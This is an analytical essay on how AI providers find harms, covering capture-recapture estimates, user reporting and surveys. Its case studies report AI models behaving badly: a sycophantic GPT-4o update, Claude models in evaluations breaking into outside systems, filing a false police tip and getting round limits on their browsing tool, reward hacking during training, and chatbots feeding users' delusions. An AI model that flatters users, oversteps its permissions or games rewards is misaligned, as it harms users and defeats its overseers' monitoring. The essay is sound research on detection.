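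Suppose users reported 40 cases of some harm, a classifier flagged 300, and 12 cases appear on both lists. The classifier caught 12 of the 40 reported cases, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all the cases, the total must be 300 / 0.3, or 1,000. With u for the reported cases, v for the flagged ones and m for those in both, the estimated total T is:

T = u × v / m = 40 × 300 / 12 = 1,000

The two lists contain 328 different cases, leaving about 672 that neither method caught. The overlap also gives rough estimates of the classifier's sensitivity (30%) and the reporting rate (12 of the 300 flagged cases, or 4%). That reporting rate is plausible. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) could match only 18 of 498 harms found in Dutch hospital records to a report or complaint.

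*Hepatitis A surveillance* counts infections using a version of the formula for small samples. With only twelve matches, that version gives about 950 cases (95% confidence interval roughly 550 to 1,350).

That interval accounts only for chance, and false flags can cause a larger error. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper about a computer-checked proof, borrows an example from ecology in which a misread DNA sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again. False flags likewise enlarge one list without adding to the overlap, so the estimate is too high. If half of the 300 flags were false, the correct total would be 500. With harm B's ten reports, 1.9 million raw flags and nine matches, the formula would give 2.1 million cases instead of one million. The provider should therefore check a sample of the flags by hand and reduce v by the share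 that are false.

The calculation also assumes that the methods are independent, meaning that a reported case is as likely to be flagged as an unreported one. This is doubtful for chatbots, because a blatant harm is easier for the victim to recognise and for the classifier to detect. If both methods tend to catch the same blatant cases, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

The error can be very large. Suppose there are actually 5,000 cases, 500 blatant and 4,500 subtle. Users report 40 of the blatant ones and none of the subtle ones. The classifier flags 150 of each, including 12 of the 40 that users reported. The provider sees the same 40 reports, 300 flags and 12 matches as before, and estimates 1,000 cases.

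*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) measured a similar failure with AI agents. Two logs recorded the agents' actions, and Theodoro repeatedly shut down both logs' delivery programs at the same moment, so the logs tended to lose the same actions. In runs of 316 to 353 actions, the estimate from the two logs alone was on average 54 too low, and its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. With a third record, of what the agents had changed by the end of the run, the interval contained the true number in 269 runs. The third record helped because it didn't depend on the delivery programs.

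The estimate would instead be too high if each method tends to catch what the other misses, because the overlap would be too small. For example, people who learn months later that a tax answer was wrong may report conversations that a classifier would not flag. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites a warning that nobody can test the independence assumption directly.

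Triage also makes the reports and flagged cases dependent. When analysts use a report to find a transcript and then add it to the flagged cases, it counts as a match even though the classifier never found it. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) compares this to setting aside some fish from the first net and counting them again in the second. In one of its simulations, where two lists passed cases to a third, assuming independence would have given an estimate of 154,400 people when the true number was 200,000.

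More elaborate models don't necessarily solve this. Jones and colleagues also looked at real lists of people in England with drug problems, drawn from treatment, arrest and probation records. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly but gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. Choosing between them required knowing how people moved between the lists.

A chatbot provider could track this fairly easily by recording how each case reached its list. If six of the 12 matches were on the list only because a report had led an analyst to the transcript, the provider should subtract those six from both the flags and the overlap. The estimate would then be 40 × 294 / 6, or 1,960 cases, nearly twice the original figure.

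## Can log analysis find a failure nobody has defined?

A provider can count harms A and B only because somebody has already described them. A new kind of failure has no definition or classifier, so somebody has to notice it first. Four episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of who notices new failures and what the companies' own measurements showed in the meantime.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

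On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to a new version of GPT-4o, then its main model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company made before the launch. Staff tested the model on sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. They also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and tracking their ratings, preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like it.

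In another check, which produced no score, experienced model designers chatted with the new version to get a feel for it, and some said it felt slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI went with the numbers over these impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

After the launch, OpenAI staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days. By Sunday, April 27, they were sure something was wrong. That night they changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's launch process still had no test for sycophancy then.

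The users' ratings were probably part of the cause. During training, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably pushed the model towards agreement. It also weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI then used the same kind of rating to judge the A/B test.

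A button can record that somebody liked an answer, but it takes a sentence or two to explain that the answer was pleasant and that the chatbot had just agreed with a terrible idea. This is a problem for the strong version of the triage position, which is that a provider needs only a button that marks a conversation for review.

OpenAI already knew about sycophancy, however. Its published rules for its models discouraged it, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were working on the related problem of emotional reliance. But the company didn't measure sycophancy when deciding whether to launch. It has since added sycophancy tests to that decision, and it promised to block launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.

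Clustering might not have helped. The version of Clio that groups conversations by what users ask for would probably have shown little difference from one week to the next, because people were asking about the same things and the change was in the answers. Somebody has to decide in advance which feature of a conversation Clio should summarise.

### Three faults that made Claude worse

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, that the cause was three separate, overlapping faults in the systems that run the model, not a change to the model itself.

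The first fault began on August 5 and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, initially 0.8% of them, to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of the model's requests. The other two faults began on August 25. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other disrupted how the software selects each next word.

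Users noticed first, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their early complaints from the usual ones that a chatbot has got worse. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped again on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with a routine-looking change to the traffic that day.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and a test that scores the finished answer can miss it. The faults also affected different models and platforms at different rates, which made the complaints look contradictory. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults.

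Averages were also misleading because once the routing fault had sent a user's request to the wrong server, that user's later requests were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a bad week while others had no trouble. An average across all users would have moved only slightly, but a programmer who had used Claude every day for months could tell that something had changed.

Later measurement showed that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the routing fault was active had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. That figure could not have come from complaints, however many there were. Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters, which is easy to write once someone has seen the problem, in this case Thai characters in the middle of an English sentence.

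The company's records must have contained evidence of the routing fault from the first day, since finding it required only the length of a request and the type of server that handled it, without reading any conversations. The complaints contained no information about servers, but they gave engineers a reason to keep looking when the evaluations did not, and according to Anthropic, users' specific examples helped isolate the faults.

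### Delusions linked to chatbots

Before there were any known cases, the psychiatrist Østergaard (2023) hypothesized in *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?* that talking to something so lifelike, while knowing it was a machine, might feed delusions in vulnerable people.

The first evidence to reach OpenAI's leaders seems to have come in emails from users. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* recounts that in March 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, and others started getting puzzling emails from people who had been having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. These people felt that it understood them as no person had and was revealing secrets of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence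 campaigns and child abuse material, but not yet for psychological distress.

Those emails were effectively narrative reports, although the senders weren't complaining. Most of the alarm came from relatives. *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies* (Klee, 2025), a Rolling Stone article from May, collected accounts from people whose partners or family members had come to believe that a chatbot had given them a cosmic mission. A spouse can compare the person with who they were six months ago, which a provider usually can't do.

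Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, was one of the people affected. Over three weeks that May, he became convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. When he realised this was false, he contacted OpenAI's support team, and the first replies were automated.

Brooks also gave the transcript to others, including Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes running classifiers over a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages. More than 85% showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was special. OpenAI and MIT had built those classifiers and released them in March 2025, two months before the conversation, so a usable tool already existed when the harm happened. But this was a single transcript, chosen because it went badly, so the results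 don't show how well the classifiers would work on ordinary traffic, where most agreement is harmless.

OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the share of users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania was the first such figure given as a rate. It changed the argument, because until then a sceptic could reasonably have said that a few dozen cases among 800 million users were about what chance would produce.

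Doctors' case reports came out later than press reports, some of them only after the estimate. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her psychiatrists read the chat logs and found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief. They also knew she had been sleeping very little and taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. An analyst might have blamed the chatbot for all of it after reading only the transcript, or overlooked the chatbot after reading only her medical notes.

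In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) then examined 391,562 messages from logs donated by 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many of the 19 belonged to a support group. The researchers defined 28 features and used software to label the messages. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Such claims, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations.

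A provider can act on that last finding, for instance by testing safeguards on very long conversations. The researchers reached it by counting, and neither the 19 people nor their doctors could have worked it out alone. But the researchers could count only because those people had identified themselves as harmed. The study had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots for just as long and stayed well, so it can't show which of the 28 features predict harm.

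Delusions are the hardest of the four cases for supporters of log analysis, because the transcripts often did not show what happened to the user afterward. A user who talks excitedly about a mathematical breakthrough may later be admitted to hospital, give up the hobby or, occasionally, turn out to be right. Someone outside had to report these outcomes before analysts knew which conversations to worry about.

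### Anthropic's searches of its own test records

After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face on July 21, 2026, Anthropic checked whether its own models had done something similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing old test records on July 23, halted all cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had found three break-ins by the next day. All three came from tests mistakenly left connected to the internet, and the earliest dated from April.

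This largely confirms the comment on Accascina's article that one company's disclosure set off the other's search, although Anthropic had already done some checking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Random sampling was unlikely to catch these incidents. They involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, so a 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance.

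Nobody affected had complained. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had detected the activity. A reporting channel for victims would have received nothing, however confidential and easy to use. A competitor's public account of its own accident prompted the investigation. That account is closer to what the SAFE exchange would circulate than to a report from a member of the public.

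To disclose quickly, Anthropic relied on AI agents for its first search of the records, and they missed the transcripts from a set of tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January.

Staff then ran the two-stage search on 481 million transcripts, including training records and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

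The four incidents involved seven of 481 million runs, or about one in 69 million. That makes them rarer than harm A, and no team of people could have found them by reading. The method probably worked because internet use leaves traces that simple software can recognise, while sycophancy and bad tax advice leave nothing so distinctive. Finding the known incidents again is reassuring, but it's a fairly weak test of the search because its designers had already seen them.

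Rereading the same records also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that they believed they were in a simulation. After closer study and some experiments, Anthropic concluded in September that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said it should have been more careful about inferring what a model believed from what the model wrote. An agent's reasoning log resembles a pilot's narrative, because both contain an explanation from the party whose conduct is in question.

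### The October report

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour. Claude models had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got round limits on their own browsing tool. Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact. It named none of the organisations involved and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, both to protect them and because they had asked it to.

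The case with the clearest timeline is a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to report a sighting that never happened. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but didn't prohibit submitting forms. A classifier that checked each run against that list could easily have passed this one.

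The police couldn't have alerted anyone either, because their system had marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they were unaware of it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic did so on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

*Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), an article on the small news site Novaknown, dates Anthropic's own discovery of the tip to September 28. The company had started reviewing old test records in July, beginning with the cybersecurity tests and leaving the tests it considered lower-risk until last. So the tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and the police learned of it nine days later.

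| What happened | When | When Anthropic found it | What led to the discovery | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins | From April | July 24 | Search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to 3 months |
| A fourth break-in | January | August | Gathering records for METR | 7 months |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | Later stage of the same review | 10 weeks |
| 20 visa applications | May and August | By October 9 | Anthropic's observation of its own tests | At most 5 months |

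The last row gives an upper limit, because October 9 is the date of disclosure and Anthropic must have known earlier. Novaknown cites a report that one application was submitted in May and the other 19 in August. If so, most were submitted after Anthropic had started searching its old records, and new incidents were occurring while staff reviewed the old ones.

Anthropic had also finished searching the 481 million transcripts by early September, nearly three weeks before it found the tip. Even a search that large is thorough only for what it was designed to find. In September Anthropic was looking for anything as serious as a break-in, and it considers the October cases much less severe. In the police test, a sign of internet access wouldn't have been suspicious, because the model was supposed to be using real websites.

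The company's monitoring in July evidently did not catch these behaviors reliably. The company has now switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

### Problems that analysts found without a report

The false tip also counts in favour of log analysis. Nobody had complained about it, and probably nobody had defined "inventing a witness statement" as a category. Anthropic apparently found it because it was searching more broadly for anything unintended its models had done.

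Training provides a better example, because an unreleased model has no users to complain. In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. No one would have listed notes to an imaginary reviewer in advance as a failure to look for. The model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Both behaviors were signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. Staff discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier point.

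Two months later, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and systematically examined the tasks. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken or misconfigured tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs.

Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from monitoring software as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. This mistake is more likely when a large share of warnings are false, because a reviewer who has rejected twenty bad ones in a row will be inclined to reject the next. In these cases, as with the controllers near Washington, the failure came after the software had correctly detected the problem.

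Clio's discovery of the spam network is another example, as are the faulty test set-ups that Anthropic's monitors found in August 2026. Models had used those set-ups without compromising anything outside them. These were near misses that software found in the logs. The nurse who catches a wrong dose does so outside the conversation, but an AI agent's near miss often happens within its own record, so the argument that near misses need a human witness is weaker for agents than for chatbots.

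There is another reason the public record probably understates how well log analysis works. A company has little reason to publish an account of a fault it quickly finds and fixes, but it needs to explain one that millions of people notice. All four main cases became public because a fault had lasted long enough to be embarrassing. Only the companies know how many other faults a classifier caught early. But most of these counterexamples come from training and testing, where staff can read everything and often know what the model was supposed to do. There are far fewer published examples of a provider using its logs to find a new kind of harm to ordinary users before any of them complained.

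### Missing information or a missing question?

These failures were missed mostly because nobody had asked the right question. The flattery was in the A/B test's transcripts, the misrouted requests were in Anthropic's server records, and the break-ins had been in test logs since January. When Anthropic looked for break-ins, it had its first answers in a day.

Some of what seemed to be missing already existed. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy and suitable classifiers, and some of its testers were uneasy. But it didn't routinely check its data for sycophancy before a launch, and it wasn't willing to act on qualitative evidence. Only the delusions clearly required information that the logs didn't contain.

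However, hindsight makes this verdict too easy. Analysts could check a log of a billion conversations for an enormous number of things, and in July 2025 nobody could have known that checking English answers for Thai characters would soon be useful.

A provider could afford to ask a thousand different questions about a million conversations every week, which would cost about $25 million a year at Clio's 2024 price. The harder problem would be false alarms. If each question had a 1% chance of raising one in a given week, staff would have an average of ten false alarms to investigate every week, in addition to any real ones. They would need a way to decide which alarms to take seriously, and checking for a sudden increase in complaints about the same problem is a fairly good one.

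Broad questions could reduce the dependence on complaints. Before a launch, a provider could give the old and new versions of a model the same thousand prompts and ask another model to list how the answers differ. The list could include "the new version praises the user much more" even if nobody had asked about sycophancy. This comparison would very likely have exposed the GPT-4o problem, and it might have exposed the stray Thai characters if the provider had run it on its live servers. It would have done little for someone whose beliefs drifted over three weeks of using a single version, because there would have been no second version to compare.

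These cases therefore support the triage position more than the view that reports contain knowledge found nowhere else, with the delusions as the main exception. They give less support to the idea that the public will raise the alarm. The people who prompted the searches included professional testers, programmers who used Claude every day, worried relatives and a rival company. The programmers could compare this week's answers with last week's, and the relatives could see a change in someone they knew well, but a person who asks a chatbot one question about a lease can do neither.

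## Do people report harms that are common and hard to notice?

If a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong notice period, the provider will hear about it from the tenant only if they notice the harm, perhaps when the landlord keeps part of the deposit, and connect it with a conversation from weeks earlier. The tenant then has to think it worth reporting, find somewhere to send a report, and write an account that somebody else can use.

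Suppose one tenant in 50 finds out the answer was wrong, and half of those connect it with the chatbot. One in five of those thinks it worth reporting, one in ten of those finds the form, and half of those write something usable. That makes one useful report for every 10,000 wrong answers. If everyone who wanted to report found the form and filled it in well, the rate would rise to one in 500. But no form could raise it above one in 50, because the other 49 tenants don't know the answer was wrong.

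### Where hospital reports get lost

Medicine has the best evidence on which steps fail. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) asked hospitals whether they knew about harms that reviewers had found among Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65. The hospitals answered about 266 harms to patients discharged in October 2018, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. They had missed about half, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*.

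According to the hospitals' explanations, as listed by TechTarget, staff hadn't considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because they were known complications or side effects. In another 20%, staff couldn't distinguish the event from the patient's disease. So in about two-thirds of the missed events, staff didn't notice the harm or identify its cause, which they had to do before they could report it. Chatbot users may well dismiss errors in the same way, because chatbots are known to make mistakes.

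Pharmacists in Ghana gave more practical reasons for not reporting drug reactions. In *Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region*, about two-thirds of 210 pharmacists blamed a lack of forms, half blamed not knowing the procedure, and 43% blamed their workload. Only 26% mentioned uncertainty about the cause. But these answers can't show how often pharmacists overlooked a reaction, because they could only name obstacles they knew about.

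The survey *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* shows that health professionals can fail to notice reactions or fail to report the ones they notice. Of 55 who had never reported a reaction, 43 said they would have done so if they had ever noticed one. Of 77 who had reported at least one, only 39 said they always reported them. An easier form might help the second group, but it wouldn't help people who believe they haven't seen a reaction.

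### Are serious harms reported more often?

The standard estimate of how many drug reactions go unreported comes from Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*. They collected 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked for reactions intensively, for example by monitoring patients, and checked how many of those reactions had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. Newer papers give similar figures, such as "up to 95%" in *Hospital Pharmacists’ Perspectives on Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, though some simply cite the 2006 review.

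*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives three examples for severe reactions. The table lists them beside the medians from Hazell and Shakir's review.

| Reactions | Evidence | Share reported |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | Median of 37 studies | 6% |
| Particular serious reactions to particular drugs | Median of 19 studies | 15% |
| Serious, general practice | Median of 5 studies | 20% |
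| Serious, hospitals | Median of 5 studies | 5% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, Canada | 674 cases | 4% |
| Anaphylaxis, Australia | 80 patients | 47.5% |
| Severe skin reactions, one Australian centre | 81 patients | 71.6% |

People seem to report serious reactions more often overall, but not reliably. Toxic epidermal necrolysis makes large areas of skin come away, so it is hard to overlook. If doctors reported only 4% of cases, they must have noticed that something was wrong in most of the cases they didn't report.

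An earlier HHS OIG review, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that reporting systems captured 14% of harms to Medicare patients. According to MDedge, staff had reported only two of the 12 deaths that medical care had caused, and serious errors were no more likely to appear in the system than mild reactions such as hives. The newer figure of about half also counts harms that hospitals found through other surveillance, so it doesn't prove that staff now report more.

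In British data, under-reporting appeared to be less common for fatal drug reactions. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) divided the number of reports of each of 20 kinds of reaction by the number of hospital admissions recorded for it. The ratios ranged from 0 to 130%. A ratio above 100% means that the hospital records were missing cases too, so some of these reporting rates may be inaccurate.

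All these figures are for trained professionals, whose job includes watching for harm. Chatbot users probably report harms at a lower rate, at least when the harm is as hard to spot as a wrong notice period.

### Harms that users like

People are even less likely to complain about a harm if they enjoyed it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They call a person disempowered if the person ends up with false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values.

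A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for each of these. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected was mild, validating a questionable belief was moderate, and confirming a delusion or inventing information was severe. For actions, the scale ran from someone asking "should I send this now?" to someone handing over decisions in many parts of their life.

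Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The severe rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate for any topic, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

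Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted. Many of these users regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and continued to believe them.

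The rates are rough. Opus's ratings were within one level of human raters' in more than 95% of cases, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" rating from one and a "severe" rating from the other count as agreement. Actual damage is probably undercounted, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude.

Sharma and colleagues also examined user ratings in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, each rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average only when users had made judgments or taken actions that weren't their own, which is unsurprising because regret was one of the signs of those cases.

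This makes complaints misleading as well as incomplete. An analyst who read only the conversations with a thumbs down would find fewer of these cases than in a random sample of rated conversations. A provider that fixed the problem might see its ratings fall, since users can like behavior that harms them. The flattering version of GPT-4o got good ratings when OpenAI tested it. Complaints would also mislead the provider about which distortion matters most. The provider could receive reports from people who regretted sending a message but hardly any from people who had adopted a false belief, although the second group was more than twice as large.

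Approval could also mean that nothing was wrong. Someone who asks Claude for a breakup message and likes the result may have got what they wanted, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings might reflect a robust human desire to defer. This is a good reason not to count every delegated message as a harm. But approval is poor evidence that a conversation was harmless if it convinced someone that intelligence agencies are stalking them, because the false belief itself makes the conversation seem helpful.

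The ratings are also a poor guide to trends. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year to late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. Claude may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. Better models may also have given people fewer simple failures to rate, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the total.

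### Flattery, errors and feedback buttons

Experiments can test users' preferences more directly, because researchers control how the chatbot behaves. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants had more confidence in the competence and integrity of a sycophantic model. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

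*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an "objective" chatbot with an ordinary one and two flattering ones. The objective chatbot came last for respect, satisfaction and trust, but the ordinary one had the highest average satisfaction and trust, ahead of both flattering ones. Users may dislike being contradicted more than they like being flattered. The discussions averaged only 3.4 exchanges, so the study can't show whether people would notice flattery, or tire of it, after a month.

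There is less evidence on whether people notice errors. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) used a language model to judge the quality of reports that an AI research tool had written. Of the users who got a high-quality report, 62.3% returned, compared with 54.7% of those who got a low-quality one. Users evidently responded to quality, but those who returned after a poor report may have missed its faults, or noticed them and still found the report useful.

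Few people press feedback buttons. Users of the research tool rated fewer than 2% of its reports. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chatbot for software developers over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of 36,000 responses, or 0.6%, spread over 2% of conversations. The study also inferred satisfaction from the wording of users' next messages, which allowed it to assess about 67% of conversations. This method would still miss mistakes that users hadn't noticed, because they wouldn't express annoyance about them.

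People give feedback far more often when asked. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), recruited users were supposed to give feedback after each completed analysis, and they submitted 96 pieces of feedback for 111 conversations. These were a few people who had agreed to join a study, so a provider couldn't expect a rate near 86% from the public. But the difference is so large that asking probably matters more than the design of the feedback button.

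These figures don't measure how often people report harms, because nobody knows how many of the unrated answers were harmful. Writing a report takes more effort than pressing a button, and *Feedback by Design* (2026) identified four barriers that keep chatbot users from giving good feedback. No large provider seems to have published how often its users send written complaints.

### NASA's survey of pilots

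Researchers can also survey people at random, as NASA did with the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), which it began in 1997 to get the reliable rates that ASRS couldn't provide. For example, ASRS reports of pilots using the wrong runway jumped in 2006 after a fatal accident of that kind in Kentucky, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by the US government's audit office.

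NASA planned to interview pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants regularly, and to track how often they experienced events such as bird strikes, icing and engine failures, but it ended up surveying only pilots. It chose telephone interviews after comparing methods in a trial with 600 pilots. Telephone interviews cost $85 each and had an 81% response rate, while postal questionnaires cost $67 each and had a 70% response rate, with some questions left blank.

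Interviewers asked pilots to count events over a recent period, eventually fixed at 60 days. A small experiment had suggested that pilots remember routine flights best over one week, but too few rare events happen in a week. The interviewers didn't ask for dates or link events to particular aircraft, partly so that pilots wouldn't worry about being identified. Pilots could count an event without knowing why it had happened.

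Between 2001 and the end of 2004, NASA completed 25,720 interviews with airline pilots. The preliminary results were plausible. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the rate at which pilots left the cockpit to deal with disruptive passengers fell from about 800 to about 300 per 100,000 flight hours. The rate of bird strikes hardly changed, which is reassuring because a general change in how pilots answered questions would have affected both rates.

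The survey also implied many more bird strikes than the FAA's database contained. Pilots only had to report strikes that caused significant damage, and researchers have estimated that up to 80% of bird strikes never reached the database. Harmless bird strikes are like slightly wrong answers from an AI system in that they happen often and give people little reason to report them.

But the sample had too many captains and pilots of large aircraft, because NASA drew it from a public list that pilots could ask to leave, then used their qualifications to pick out those likely to work for airlines. Interviewers never located about a quarter of the sample, so GAO put the response rate at roughly 64% to 67%, below the 80% that NASA's team often cited. Two pilots in the same cockpit could also report the same bird strike, which made it hard to estimate a national total from their answers.

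The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) was harsher. It found many implausibly large counts and answers rounded to convenient numbers, and recommended against using the public data to calculate rates or trends. However, the committee had only a redacted version of the data, and it endorsed surveys as a way to measure aviation safety. GAO called the project a successful proof of concept but agreed that a new survey would need a better sample.

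The survey ended with its estimates still in dispute. The FAA, which NASA had expected to use the results, disputed them and thought the questions were too subjective. In January 2007 NASA passed a web version of the survey to the largest pilots' union, which never fully put it into use. Later that year NASA refused a reporter's request for the data, and Congress held hearings. NASA released heavily redacted answers that December and said it had no intention of analysing them, according to AIN's *NASA Releases Pilot Survey Results* (2008). Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA* reports that the project had cost more than $11 million and quotes the survey's designers as saying the data were good and ready for analysis.

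### What a survey of AI users could show

Suppose a provider has 100 million users who each have ten conversations a week, and it interviews 25,000 randomly chosen users about the past 60 days. Together they would have had about 2.1 million conversations. At the rates used earlier for the two invented harms, the sample would include about 2,100 wrong notice periods, but there would be only a 20% chance that it included even one wiped hard drive. NASA had the same difficulty with rare events. One statistician who had worked on the project estimated that detecting changes in the rate of complete engine failure would take about 40,000 pilots.

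If one tenant in 50 had found out about the mistake, about 43 people in the sample could mention it. That would imply that about 170,000 users had discovered such a mistake, an estimate that no number of complaints could provide. It would still be far below the true total of 8.6 million wrong answers, because most tenants wouldn't know about the mistake.

Better questions could reveal some of the harms that people don't report. An interviewer could ask tenants what notice period applies to them and compare the answer with their lease, which would reveal a false belief even if the tenant didn't know it was false. With permission, researchers could also have experts read the same people's AI transcripts and calculate what share of those who got bad advice had realised it, a figure missing from most arguments about reporting.

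The choice of whom to interview would matter as much as it did for NASA. A list of current users would leave out anyone who quit after a bad experience. A sample of the general public would include those people and relatives who had seen a user change, although several relatives might describe the same person. Even a good sample would contain few severe cases. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That is only 17 or 18 of every 25,000 weekly users, and they might be among the least likely to agree to an interview.

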